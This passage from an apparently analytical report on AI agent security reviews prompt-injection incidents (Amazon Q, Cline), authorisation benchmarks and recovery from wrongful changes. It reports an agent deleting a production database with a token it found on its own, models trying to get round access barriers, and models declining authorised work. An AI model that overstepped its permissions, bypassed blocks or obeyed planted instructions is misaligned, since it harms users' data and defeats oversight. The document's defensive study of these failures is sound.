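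The planted instruction told Amazon Q to delete local files and cloud resources, including stored data, servers and user accounts, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). The code reached users' computers, but a syntax error prevented it from running, so AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing in customers' systems.

AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installations of the extension, but this figure covers its whole history, not just the tampered version. In *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, McLaughlin criticised how long the company took to tell customers.

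The incident is good evidence that someone was willing to attempt mass deletion through an AI assistant, or at least to appear to. It provides little evidence of how much such an attempt would destroy, because the only thing known to have stopped it was a mistake in the code. Amazon Q's confirmations might not have caught every command. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged Rehberger's later findings that some commands could run without human confirmation if a user's open chat session accessed a malicious file.

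In February 2026, an attack that relied partly on planted text put unwanted software on the machines of people using Cline, another coding assistant. Cline used an AI bot to sort problem reports posted on its public GitHub page. On 9 February, after Cline had failed to respond to him, the researcher Adnan Khan published a way to exploit the bot. Eight days later, an unknown attacker used the same flaw to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, as Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) recounts. Khan said in a statement included in the AI Incident Database that he had tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's repository.

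*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to a problem report with an instruction planted in its title. The attacker eventually obtained the token that Cline used to publish its program on npm, a public library of software packages. According to Snyk, the attack combined the planted text with known kinds of weakness in Cline's build process and credential handling.

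Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the unauthorised version differed from the previous one only in a script that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project, and Cline stresses that the package delivered no malicious code, but users hadn't agreed to install a second agent that could control their computers. Cline published a clean version and revoked the stolen token after about eight hours. Its extensions for code editors were unaffected.

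*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in that time. The number of machines may have been smaller than the title suggests, since automated systems also download packages and a single machine can download one more than once.

Cline's case comes closest to the attacks that researchers have demonstrated, because a model followed instructions in a stranger's text and the result reached the public. But the permission belonged to Cline's own build process, not to a plugin that a user had approved on a consent screen.

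### A deleted database with no attacker

On 24 April 2026 a coding assistant deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The assistant, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

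The assistant found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to send the request. Nine seconds later the database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. Crane restored a copy from three months earlier. On the Saturday, customers arrived to pick up cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

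Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete a database. He blames Railway for offering no way to limit a token's powers. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens did exist, for a single workspace or project, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice clear. On either account, a token intended for a minor task could delete everything PocketOS had stored on Railway.

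Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted data immediately. The company later recovered PocketOS's database and changed the API to allow the same 48 hours. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

The assistant didn't use a plugin. Abdelwahab argues that Railway's MCP server would have been safer because users choose which projects it can reach, its tokens are short-lived and it offers only a fixed set of actions. Crane counters that the server relies on the same permission system that had just failed him. Neither tested what would have happened if the assistant had used the server.

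Crane also quotes a "confession" in which the model listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, since a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. More importantly, by Crane's account, the assistant already had rules against destructive commands that nobody had requested, and they didn't prevent the deletion.

### Gaps in the public record

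The four incidents differ in ways that are easy to lose when people cite them together as attacks by or through AI.

| Incident | Was there an attacker? | Did a model follow planted text? | Did it use a plugin's permission? | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salesloft Drift | Yes | No | Yes | Attackers copied data and deleted query jobs |
| Amazon Q | Yes | No, the code failed | No | A tampered extension reached users |
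| Cline | Yes | Yes | No | Users received software they hadn't requested |
| PocketOS | No | No | No | A database disappeared until Railway recovered it |

No incident has "yes" in all three middle columns. This is somewhat reassuring, because plugins that can change data have been in use since 2023. But an attack through a valid permission can be hard to recognise. A user who finds a contact missing might think that they or the assistant deleted it by mistake. Zenity similarly says that everything the agent did in AgentForger would have looked like normal work.

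Theft is better documented than destruction. Many kinds of criminals can use stolen passwords and customer lists, while deleting a stranger's records benefits only someone who wants to harm or blackmail that person. The shortage of destructive cases could therefore reflect attackers' motives more than limits on what plugins can do.

The number of published demonstrations is a poor guide to the number of attacks because it reflects how active researchers are. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team showed that any other browser extension could make Claude's extension for Chrome read a user's mail and documents. Researchers also have little reason to publish failed attempts, and nobody publishes how many plugin actions run each day, so nobody can calculate how often an action serves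 an attacker.

Many of the researchers work for companies that sell protection, and Salt Security and Zenity both promoted their products when announcing their findings. The flaws were real, since the vendors fixed them, but claims about how widespread a danger is, such as Tenet's count of exposed organisations, call for more caution. Companies that suffer an incident have an interest in playing it down, and the statements that nobody lost data in the PluginLab and Amazon Q cases come largely from the companies responsible.

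Damage without an attacker seems fairly common. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm by themselves. Cyera also sells security products, and people may be more willing to talk about an assistant's mistake than about a break-in. Still, for a company deciding whether to let an assistant delete records, a mistake may currently be a more likely cause of loss than an attack. That could change. In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to plant instructions for AI agents.

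## Whether models refuse actions nobody authorised

Researchers can measure how often a model acts on requests it should refuse by running controlled tests, in which they choose the requests and count the results. Incidents don't reveal this rate, because nobody knows how many such requests models receive. Earlier benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) such as InjecAgent and AgentDojo, both from 2024, planted instructions in the results of simulated actions and counted how often models followed them. A model could resist all of these attacks by ignoring every instruction in a document, but then it couldn't help someone whose colleagues send tasks by memo. A better test keeps the requested action the same and varies only who asked for it or what that person is allowed to do.

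### One memo with two possible authors

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair share most details, including the user's request, the document and the action in question. They differ in only one piece of information from the host, which makes the action right in one scenario and wrong in the other.

In one pair, an employee of a fictional firm, Aquila Consulting, asks an assistant to read a memo and complete any action items in it. The memo's heading gives its source as the office of the Head of Strategy. The memo asks the reader to send the contact list of a client, Meridian Health, to a colleague's Aquila address. Above the memo, the host adds a label with the author's address and whether the host has verified the author.

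In one half, the label names a verified Aquila colleague. The model should send the list, because the user asked it to do what the memo requests and the memo comes from inside the firm. In the other half, the label names someone at Meridian Health whose identity the host could not verify. The memo still has the Head of Strategy's heading, but an outsider wrote it, so the model should send nothing. The recipient works at Aquila in both halves, so checking only the destination would not reveal the problem.

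A model passes a pair only if it gets both halves right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. A model that chose by coin toss on each half would pass 25% of pairs.

In 45 of the pairs, as in the memo example, only the author changes. These pairs are the closest to the plugin attacks described earlier, because the attacker only supplies text. In another 45, a verified user requests an action that the user's session permits in only one version of each pair, which is the confused deputy in its narrow sense. In the other 45, a verified colleague's document requests an action that the session might not permit, so a model that treats a trusted author as sufficient permission will fail.

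### How the ten models did

Siu and colleagues first gave the models no information about authors or permissions. This matches the code they examined from four open-source hosts: OpenClaw (the agent that the tampered Cline release installed) and three related systems. These hosts check whether a message may reach the model, but none passes the user's permissions to the model. The researchers then added source labels, a list of the session's granted scopes, or both. Each row of the table covers 1,350 results, from ten models on 135 pairs.

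| What the host told the model | Right in both halves | Acted in both | Acted in neither | Wrong in both halves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% | 4.7% |
| Source labels | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% |
| Granted scopes | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% | 1.6% |
| Labels and scopes | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |

The 5.8% in the top row is luck. Without the extra information, a model sees the same input in both halves of a pair, so it can pass only by giving two different answers to it. Models got both halves wrong almost as often, as expected from chance. The more informative figure is the 55.2% of pairs in which the models carried out the request whether or not anyone had authorised it.

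With source labels and a list of scopes, the models passed 49.3% of pairs and refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%. Source labels alone raised the pass rate on the memo pairs from 6.2% to 49.6%, and the models refused 91% of requests from unverified authors. Adding the list of scopes made six of the ten models do worse on these pairs than labels alone. Those six carried out fewer of the genuine memos, though they refused requests from unverified authors at least as often.

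The average combines models with opposite faults. Given both kinds of information, Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, MiMo v2.5 Pro and GLM 5.1 refused 98% to 100% of unauthorised requests but completed 33% to 61% of authorised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best pass rate, 64.4%, and was the only model to refuse more than 90% of unauthorised requests while completing more than 70% of authorised ones.

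A label also has to be hard to fake. Siu and colleagues put forged labels and forged grants of permission inside documents, and the models followed them in 25 of 300 runs. Six models never did. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 forged grants and MiniMax M2.7 accepted 6 of 15, even though their instructions were to count only information from the host.

The main results seem fairly stable. When the researchers ran the benchmark five times on five of the models, a single run differed from the average by 3 percentage points. The relevant information also helped in the same way in 45 pairs they built in a fictional hospital. But they ran the tests on 24 April and 3 May 2026, and the developers have since released stronger models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and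 GPT-5.4 are therefore a poor guide to either company's current models.

### Why blocking leaves a gap

Siu and colleagues also calculated that if the host blocked every unauthorised call and allowed every authorised one, the pass rate would rise only from 49.3% to 62.9%. The gain would come from the 13.6% of pairs in which the model acted in both halves, because the host would stop the unauthorised call and let the authorised one through.

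In the remaining 37.1%, the model didn't carry out the authorised request. The host can stop a call the model makes, but it can't act if the model makes no call. More information didn't help much, since the models completed between 61% and 63% of authorised requests under every condition.

To find out why, the researchers examined 500 of these failures. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, without referring to any label or scope. In another 12%, it cited missing authorisation when the host had given no such information. Some of the gap comes from the test itself. With labels and scopes, 15% of the failures happened because the model reached the five-turn limit, sometimes after trying to read a file that the test didn't provide. Excluding those runs raises the completion rate from 62.9% to 66.7%.

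The scoring also penalises a model for checking with the user. A run ends when the model replies without calling an action, so asking "Shall I send this?" fails the authorised half just as a refusal does. Many people would want an assistant to ask before emailing a client list because of a memo. Siu and colleagues assume that a verified colleague may give the assistant a task, which is reasonable in some offices but too permissive in others. The 37% is therefore better read as the share of authorised requests the models didn't complete unaided than as the share they wrongly refused.

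A perfect block would be harder to build for the memo pairs than for pairs where the answer depends on the user's permissions, which the host can look up. For the memo pairs, the host would have to know which text caused the call, and that requires a design that tracks where data came from.

### Injection tests by the developers

Developers publish prompt-injection results for newer models in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. These tests measure how often attacks succeed but don't pair each attack with a legitimate version of the same request, so their results can't be compared directly with SudoBench's.

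OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, in which the malicious instructions are in outside content, compared with 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Sol already failed against only about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious instructions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The indirect rate matters more for plugin users, because a stranger's instructions would reach the model that way, in an email or web page.

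OpenAI ran this test with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. A model should do well against the kind of attack it was trained on, so the outside test that OpenAI reports is more useful. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used 1,810 attacks on models that were writing code, operating a computer or calling actions. The attackers' goals included destroying data and making unauthorised payments. Within 15 attempts, an attack succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The attacks came from contests held by April 2026 and were not written for Astra, so attacks designed for it might succeed more often.

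Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported them from the February 2026 system card. The last four rows below are all for this model.

| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
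| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding task | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

A company that read only the coding result would wrongly conclude that the problem is solved. The table also can't be used to rank OpenAI against Anthropic, because the attacks, tasks and numbers of attempts all differ.

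Newer models don't improve on every test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but that its scores on coding and computer-use safety fell between those of two earlier models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* includes researchers' objection that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection and that Anthropic had reported this under a reassuring headline. The researchers found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) calls the next version, Mythos 5.1, the company's most robust model yet on an outside injection benchmark.

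### How to read an attack success rate

A low rate per attempt can still be dangerous if the attacker can try many times. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one reveals nothing about the next. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

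Attempts are seldom independent, though. If attacks always succeed in one of a test's 100 scenarios and never in the other 99, the average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but repeating every attack 100 times would succeed in only that one scenario. Real models are somewhere between this case and full independence, because some tasks and wordings are much riskier than others.

Repeated attempts made attacks on Opus 4.6 far more successful, but much less so than if the attempts had been independent. The success rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% after 200. With independent attempts, it would have reached about 86% after ten and practically 100% long before 200.

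When the same attacks are repeated, variation between scenarios can only push the result below the formula's. An attacker who learns from failures can get a higher result than the formula gives. With a plugin, the attacker often can't see why an attempt failed, but could practise on their own account with the same product and send only the version that works.

For an attacker with many targets, the expected number of successes matters more than the chance of at least one. If someone emails 10,000 people whose assistants read their mail, a rate of 0.21% gives 21 successes on average. That average holds even if the attempts are not independent, but the actual number could then vary more, because the same message sent to the same model might work on hundreds of people or on nobody. A success here means that the assistant follows the text in the email, which would not always lead to damage.

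Scheduled agents give an attacker more attempts against one person. The agent in the AgentForger demonstration ran every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If an ordinary scheduled agent read new mail that often, a stranger would have many chances to plant instructions the agent follows.

### Overstepping without an attacker

A model can also do something unauthorised because it misjudges what the user wants. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with mail, web browsing, project management and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions on when the model must get the user's approval.

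| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

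Astra did much better than Sol even without the policy. The policy cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions by about four fifths but changed Astra's overall rate only slightly. OpenAI counts payments and messages separately from destructive actions, so the zeros in the last row don't cover mistaken payments, which can be just as hard to undo. Like the confirmation flags in Yao and colleagues' deletion runs, the policy works only if the model follows it.

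Another of OpenAI's tests examined what models do after they are blocked. Each run started just after the model had met a barrier, such as an access error. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The PocketOS deletion began in a similar way. SudoBench stops as soon as the model calls the action in question, so its calculation for a perfect block assumes that the model doesn't then look for another way.

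OpenAI describes these barriers as mostly low-stakes, and it ran the test without other safeguards that might have stopped the model. In a related test, a second model rejected the first model's command as unsafe. Sol tried to get past the rejection in 5% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI built both tests after finishing Astra's training, so Astra could not have been trained on them. When a host blocks one call, the model may still try a different action to reach the same result.

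### What simulated workspaces leave out

Calls in SudoBench have no real effects. After requesting an action, the model gets a one-line reply if the run continues. A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, and OpenAI lists this awareness among the limitations of its own results.

The host's labels in SudoBench are always accurate because Siu and colleagues exclude attacks on identity checks. In a real company, an attacker who has taken over an employee's account would get the label of a verified colleague. AgentForger sent its fraudulent Teams messages from such an account, and a model that followed the labels perfectly would accept them as genuine.

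The mix of requests is unrealistic too. Half of SudoBench's scenarios are unauthorised, while almost everything an office assistant receives is probably genuine. Users would notice refusals of ordinary work far more often than blocked attacks, and might well switch to a more permissive model or setting. OpenAI's workplace tasks are deliberately difficult, so its 3.0% is likely higher than the rate in routine work.

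Most of these tests also leave out some surrounding controls, such as approval prompts and account limits, which would stop some wrong calls. But a real session can run for hours and include dozens of documents, while a SudoBench run has at most five turns and usually one document. A warning about an author may have less effect when the model read it fifty messages ago.

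## What a wrongful action does to the connected system

A planted instruction can damage a connected system even when the system's own checks work as intended. Whether the action violated the system's integrity depends on which changes count as proper. Computer scientists have worked on that question since the 1970s, first for military systems and then for business accounts.

### Biba's model

Kenneth Biba set out his model of integrity in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force. For Biba, a system has integrity if people can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code is a good one. A payroll program that exactly follows a stingy pay policy has integrity, and loses it if an outsider alters the program to pay more.

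Biba calls an improper change "sabotage". Sabotage is direct if the attacker writes to the protected data, and indirect if the attacker supplies bad data or a bad program that a trusted program then uses. He compares the two to stabbing someone and poisoning their food. Prompt injection is indirect sabotage, since the attacker only supplies text and the assistant makes the change.

In the model, every program and piece of data has an integrity level. For data, the level depends on how much harm someone could do by sabotaging it. Integrity is separate from secrecy. Biba's example is a database of interstate roads that anyone may read but very few people should be able to change, because military planners would rely on it in an emergency.

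Under the strictest version of the policy, a program may not read data below its own level or change data above it. If a program *s* reads *a* and then writes to *b*, their levels must satisfy

level(*b*) ≤ level(*s*) ≤ level(*a*).

If another program then reads *b* and writes to *c*, *c*'s level can be no higher than *b*'s. Biba proves that the same holds for a chain of any length, so information never ends up somewhere more trusted than where it started. Text from a web page could not influence a customer database, however many programs passed it along.

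An assistant with a mail plugin and a database plugin breaks this policy in ordinary use. The database has a high level, while incoming email has a low level because anyone can send it. If the assistant has its user's level, editing the database satisfies the rule on writing, and the token proves that the user granted access. But the assistant already broke the rule on reading when it opened the email. Authenticating every call doesn't prevent this, because authentication identifies the caller without checking what the caller has read.

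Biba also describes a more flexible version, in which a program may read anything but drops to the level of the least trusted thing it has read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents. Its rule resembles the proposal David C repeated for lowering a model's permissions, but it still lets a trusted channel endorse a high-integrity action after the model has read untrusted text. Biba found that his flexible version had "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program could lose access to data it needed and have to restart. Assistants have the same problem. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that treating a whole screen as untrusted would preserve integrity but make an agent that operates a computer useless.

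Most current plugins are closer to a third version of Biba's integrity policy, which restricts what a program may change but not what it may read. Biba accepted that this version gives weaker protection. He made the program responsible for checking its inputs and required someone to verify that it does. Nobody can yet verify this for a language model, because tests can only estimate how often it fails to check them.

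A looser rule would let assistants use email as information but not as a source of orders. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this instruction integrity, which requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. The rule is more practical than Biba's, but it can let through actions based on false information. If a user asks an assistant to update a supplier's bank details from the supplier's latest email, and a fraudster wrote that email, the rule would allow the update because the user requested it, whereas Biba's strict policy would block it.

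### Clark and Wilson's model

David Clark and David Wilson addressed this kind of fraud in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They started from bookkeeping, where the main concern is whether the records are correct. In their model, people can change protected data only through approved procedures, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. To change an account balance, for example, a clerk has to use a procedure that makes matching entries and adds a line to a permanent log. The system also lists which users may run which procedures on which data.

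They combine this with separation of duty. To buy something, a company has to authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and approve the payment. If different people do these jobs, one dishonest employee can't pay for goods that never arrived.

Unlike Biba's strict policy, the Clark-Wilson model allows untrusted input, but a procedure that accepts it must turn every input into valid data or reject it. For example, a procedure for changing bank details could refuse a new account number until someone had phoned the supplier. A plugin action can meet this standard if it does one narrow job and checks the values, but not if it is an "update record" action that accepts any value in the right format. The AI model that chooses the values can't serve as the approved procedure either, because nobody can certify how it will respond to every possible email.

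Plugins can also weaken separation of duty. If an administrator sets up one connection for everyone, the plugin may be able to both create a supplier and pay it, even though no employee is allowed to do both. Separate accounts don't entirely solve this, because two employees' assistants might read the same planted document and both act on it. Clark and Wilson's safeguard works because it is hard to corrupt several people at once, and two copies of the same model are much less independent than two people.

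### Four kinds of damage

| Damage | Example | How people tend to notice it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | A customer record disappears | Someone looks for it, or a program that needs it fails |
| Silent alteration | A supplier's account number changes | The supplier complains that it hasn't been paid |
| False addition | An invoice appears for goods nobody ordered | Someone compares invoices with orders |
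| Changed permission or setting | A mail rule starts forwarding copies to an outsider | Someone reviews the settings |

Deletions are usually the easiest to notice, though a rarely used record could be missing for months before anyone notices. False additions are harder to notice because they leave nothing missing. Once found, they are easier to repair than alterations because there is no earlier value to recover.

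A changed permission may leave all the business data intact at first and do harm only when someone uses the new access. Restoring the data from a backup may not undo the permission change. Biba found that in Multics, a shared computer system of the time, anyone who could modify a directory could give themselves or someone else access to everything beneath it. AgentForger showed a similar danger in ChatGPT, where changing one setting removed the approval step for everything the agent did afterwards.

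### Why silent alteration can be worse than deletion

A database's checks accept a plausible false price, just as they accept an attacker's well-formed account number. *Trusted Recovery from Information Attacks* (Jajodia, Ammann and Liu, 2001) gives the example of repricing merchandise, which managers need to do but fraudsters can easily exploit. Massive damage gets an immediate response, but small changes can go unnoticed for a long time while honest users spread the damage by basing their own work on the false values. Automatic copying between databases spreads it further.

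The longer this goes on, the less useful a backup becomes. A company can restore the database to its pre-attack state, but it then loses all the valid work done since. *Recovery from “Bad” User Transactions* describes the usual result as a long outage, after which staff often have to re-enter many valid transactions by hand. To keep the valid work, the company would have to separate the transactions that used a false value from those that didn't. Jajodia and colleagues found that database systems of the time couldn't do this because they didn't record which transactions had read which data. Shutting the system down for repairs also helps the attacker if the aim was to disrupt the business.

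Repair is even harder when the false values have reached other companies' services. *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes an attacker who breaks into the service that manages a company's permissions, gains the right to edit employee records, and corrupts other services from there. Automatic repair requires each service to have kept detailed logs and to accept corrections from the others. If one service doesn't take part, the damage there remains, along with anything that spread from it. A service may also need the user's credentials to correct data elsewhere, so revoking a plugin's token, the obvious first response to an attack, could remove the access needed for repair.

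Deletion is still worse if there is no other copy. But people tend to notice a deletion while a recent backup is still a good substitute for the current data.

### Logs that name the user

Someone has to identify the wrongful changes before repairing them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that services often log an agent's call as if the user had made the change, so the connected service's log may not show which changes were the agent's. If an employee edited 30 records by hand and the assistant edited 200, the log may attribute all 230 edits to the employee. A token that identifies both the user and the agent would let the service record which of them made each change.

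Recording the agent's name only narrows the search for a wrongful action, because the same agent also does legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their environments. They infer that accountability may be missing in about three quarters of deployments. That is probably too pessimistic, because the other 72% would include organisations that could trace actions in most of their environments but not all.

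*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that ordinary logs can't, in general, show which job an agent's action belonged to. Suppose a user gives the same agent two jobs, updating addresses and tidying a price list, and the agent works on both at once. The log lists each edit with its time, account and record, but not its job. The log would be the same if the edits were divided between the jobs differently, so it can't establish which division is right. Investigators may be able to make a good guess from timing and subject matter, but they can be sure only if the system records the job when the action runs.

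(The paper's own example doesn't illustrate this, because the two assignments it compares turn out to be identical. The proof doesn't depend on the example.)

Even a perfect record of jobs would not separate wrongful edits from proper ones. If an email about an address change contained a planted instruction, the wrongful and proper edits would all belong to the address job. Biba proposed a kind of audit that would help by labeling each record with the lowest integrity level of any information that could have influenced it. An investigator could then start with records the agent changed after reading outside email. For an assistant that reads email all day, though, that might be nearly every record it changed.

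### Effects that outlast the task

Trofimov and Novikov model what remains in the outside world when an agent's task goes wrong. They separate the effects that occurred from the information available to the program running the agent, which may have confirmation that a call worked, confirmation that it failed, or no answer. At the end of the task, the program either commits, accepting the results, or aborts. If it aborts, it can try to compensate for an effect with a second action, such as a refund. They count a task as safe if the effects that remain are consistent with whether the program committed or aborted.

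In one example, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total is €100 over budget, so the agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the user loses €900 even though every call worked as the provider intended.

The flight is what Trofimov and Novikov call residue, an effect that survives an aborted task. Of the eight patterns in their catalogue, two others matter most for wrongful actions. In contaminated work, the program withdraws an action but keeps a later one that depends on it. For example, one part of a task reserves a meeting room and another sends invitations naming it. If the first part cancels the reservation, the invitations name a room that nobody has booked. Being able to cancel the invitations doesn't prevent the problem, because guests have already received them.

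The third pattern involves someone outside the system. A company sends a supplier an offer, the supplier acts on it, and the company then withdraws the offer. The withdrawal works, but no program on the company's side can reverse what the supplier did, so the only reliable protection is to control when outsiders can see the offer.

The model covers failures such as crashes, lost replies and abandoned plans. Trofimov and Novikov explicitly exclude security violations, so applying it to attacks is an extension. In a typical plugin attack, every call succeeds and the task appears to finish normally. The model can still be applied by treating the wrongful task as one that should have aborted, and the discovery of the attack as a very late abort. The three patterns then carry over. The main difference is that an attacker can choose the effects that are hardest to reverse, whereas failures happen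 by accident.

### Why the result of a call is not enough

Many plugin actions return only a result, such as "success" or an error. If an agent sends a payment for an invoice and the connection drops before the reply arrives, it can't tell whether the payment went through. Trying again may pay the invoice twice, and assuming that the payment worked may leave it unpaid. A refund might return money that never left the account, and if the agent abandons the task, the payment may stand. Waiting may not help, because the reply may never come. To choose safely, the agent needs something more from the payment service, such as a way to look up the payment or a guarantee that repeating the same request won't pay again.

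In an attack, the connected system usually replies, but a reply of "success" isn't enough for recovery because it doesn't include the overwritten value, a list of the workflows that have since used the new value, or a way to reverse the change. If the task makes irreversible changes in several services, the agent also can't make them all take effect at once, so a crash after the first change leaves the task half done.

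Trofimov and Novikov therefore conclude that no program can guarantee recovery in general if it can only call actions and read the results. They derive this from their definitions and leave formal proofs for later work. A particular plugin can better support recovery by offering status checks, old values or provisional bookings. MCP's standard annotations can't fully describe these features, so an agent has to learn them one plugin at a time. MCP has added experimental "tasks", which let the caller check on a slow action later, but cancelling a task doesn't undo what it has already done.

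### An example with 200 records and 40 invoices

Suppose that at 9:00 a wholesaler's assistant reads an email with a planted instruction and changes the discount on 200 customer records from 5% to 15%. Both are ordinary values, so the database accepts the change. At 10:00 a recurring workflow copies the 200 records to the billing system, which starts emailing invoices to these customers at a rate of 20 an hour. An employee notices the error at noon, after 40 invoices have gone out.

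An effect is restorable if the company can put back the exact earlier state from stored data, correctable if someone can make up for it with further work, and permanent if nothing can remove it.

| Effect | Number | Without a backup | With a backup from 8:00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered customer records | 200 | Correctable, using signed contracts | Restorable |
| False copies in billing | 200 | Correctable, once the records are right | Restorable |
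| Wrong invoices in the accounts | 40 | Correctable, by cancelling and reissuing | Correctable |
| Emails delivered to customers | 40 | Permanent | Permanent |

The altered records are residue, and the billing copies and invoices are contaminated work. Restoring the billing system from a backup could also erase the 40 invoices, but the customers would still have them, so the accounts should show both the mistake and the correction.

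The next table shows what happens if the employee notices an hour later, if the company has the backup, or if the billing system holds each invoice for a while before sending it.

| Situation | Restorable | Correctable | Permanent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery at noon, no backup or hold | 0 | 440 | 40 | 480 |
| Discovery at 13:00 | 0 | 460 | 60 | 520 |
| Discovery at noon, with the backup | 400 | 40 | 40 | 480 |
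| Discovery at noon, one-hour hold | 0 | 440 | 20 | 460 |
| Discovery at noon, three-hour hold | 0 | 440 | 0 | 440 |
| Discovery at noon, backup and three-hour hold | 400 | 40 | 0 | 440 |

Each hour of delay adds 20 wrong invoices and 20 emails, until all 200 customers have received one. If someone discovers the problem *t* hours after 10:00 and the hold lasts *h* hours, the number of permanent effects is 20 × (*t* − *h*), or zero if the hold is at least as long as the delay. A hold therefore helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and it also delays every genuine invoice. The backup saves a lot of work but can't recall emails.

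The 400 in the backup rows is also correct only if the company knows which records to restore. If staff made 150 genuine changes to the database that morning, restoring the whole database would erase them. Restoring only the discounts avoids most of that loss. But if 30 of the genuine changes were discounts that the same employee entered by hand, the log contains 230 discount changes under that employee's name, and someone has to check them.

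If the company corrects the billing system first, the next run of the workflow will copy the false discounts back into it from the customer records. Staff should pause the workflow, correct the customer records and then correct billing. They also need to remove the planted email, or the assistant may read it again and repeat the change.

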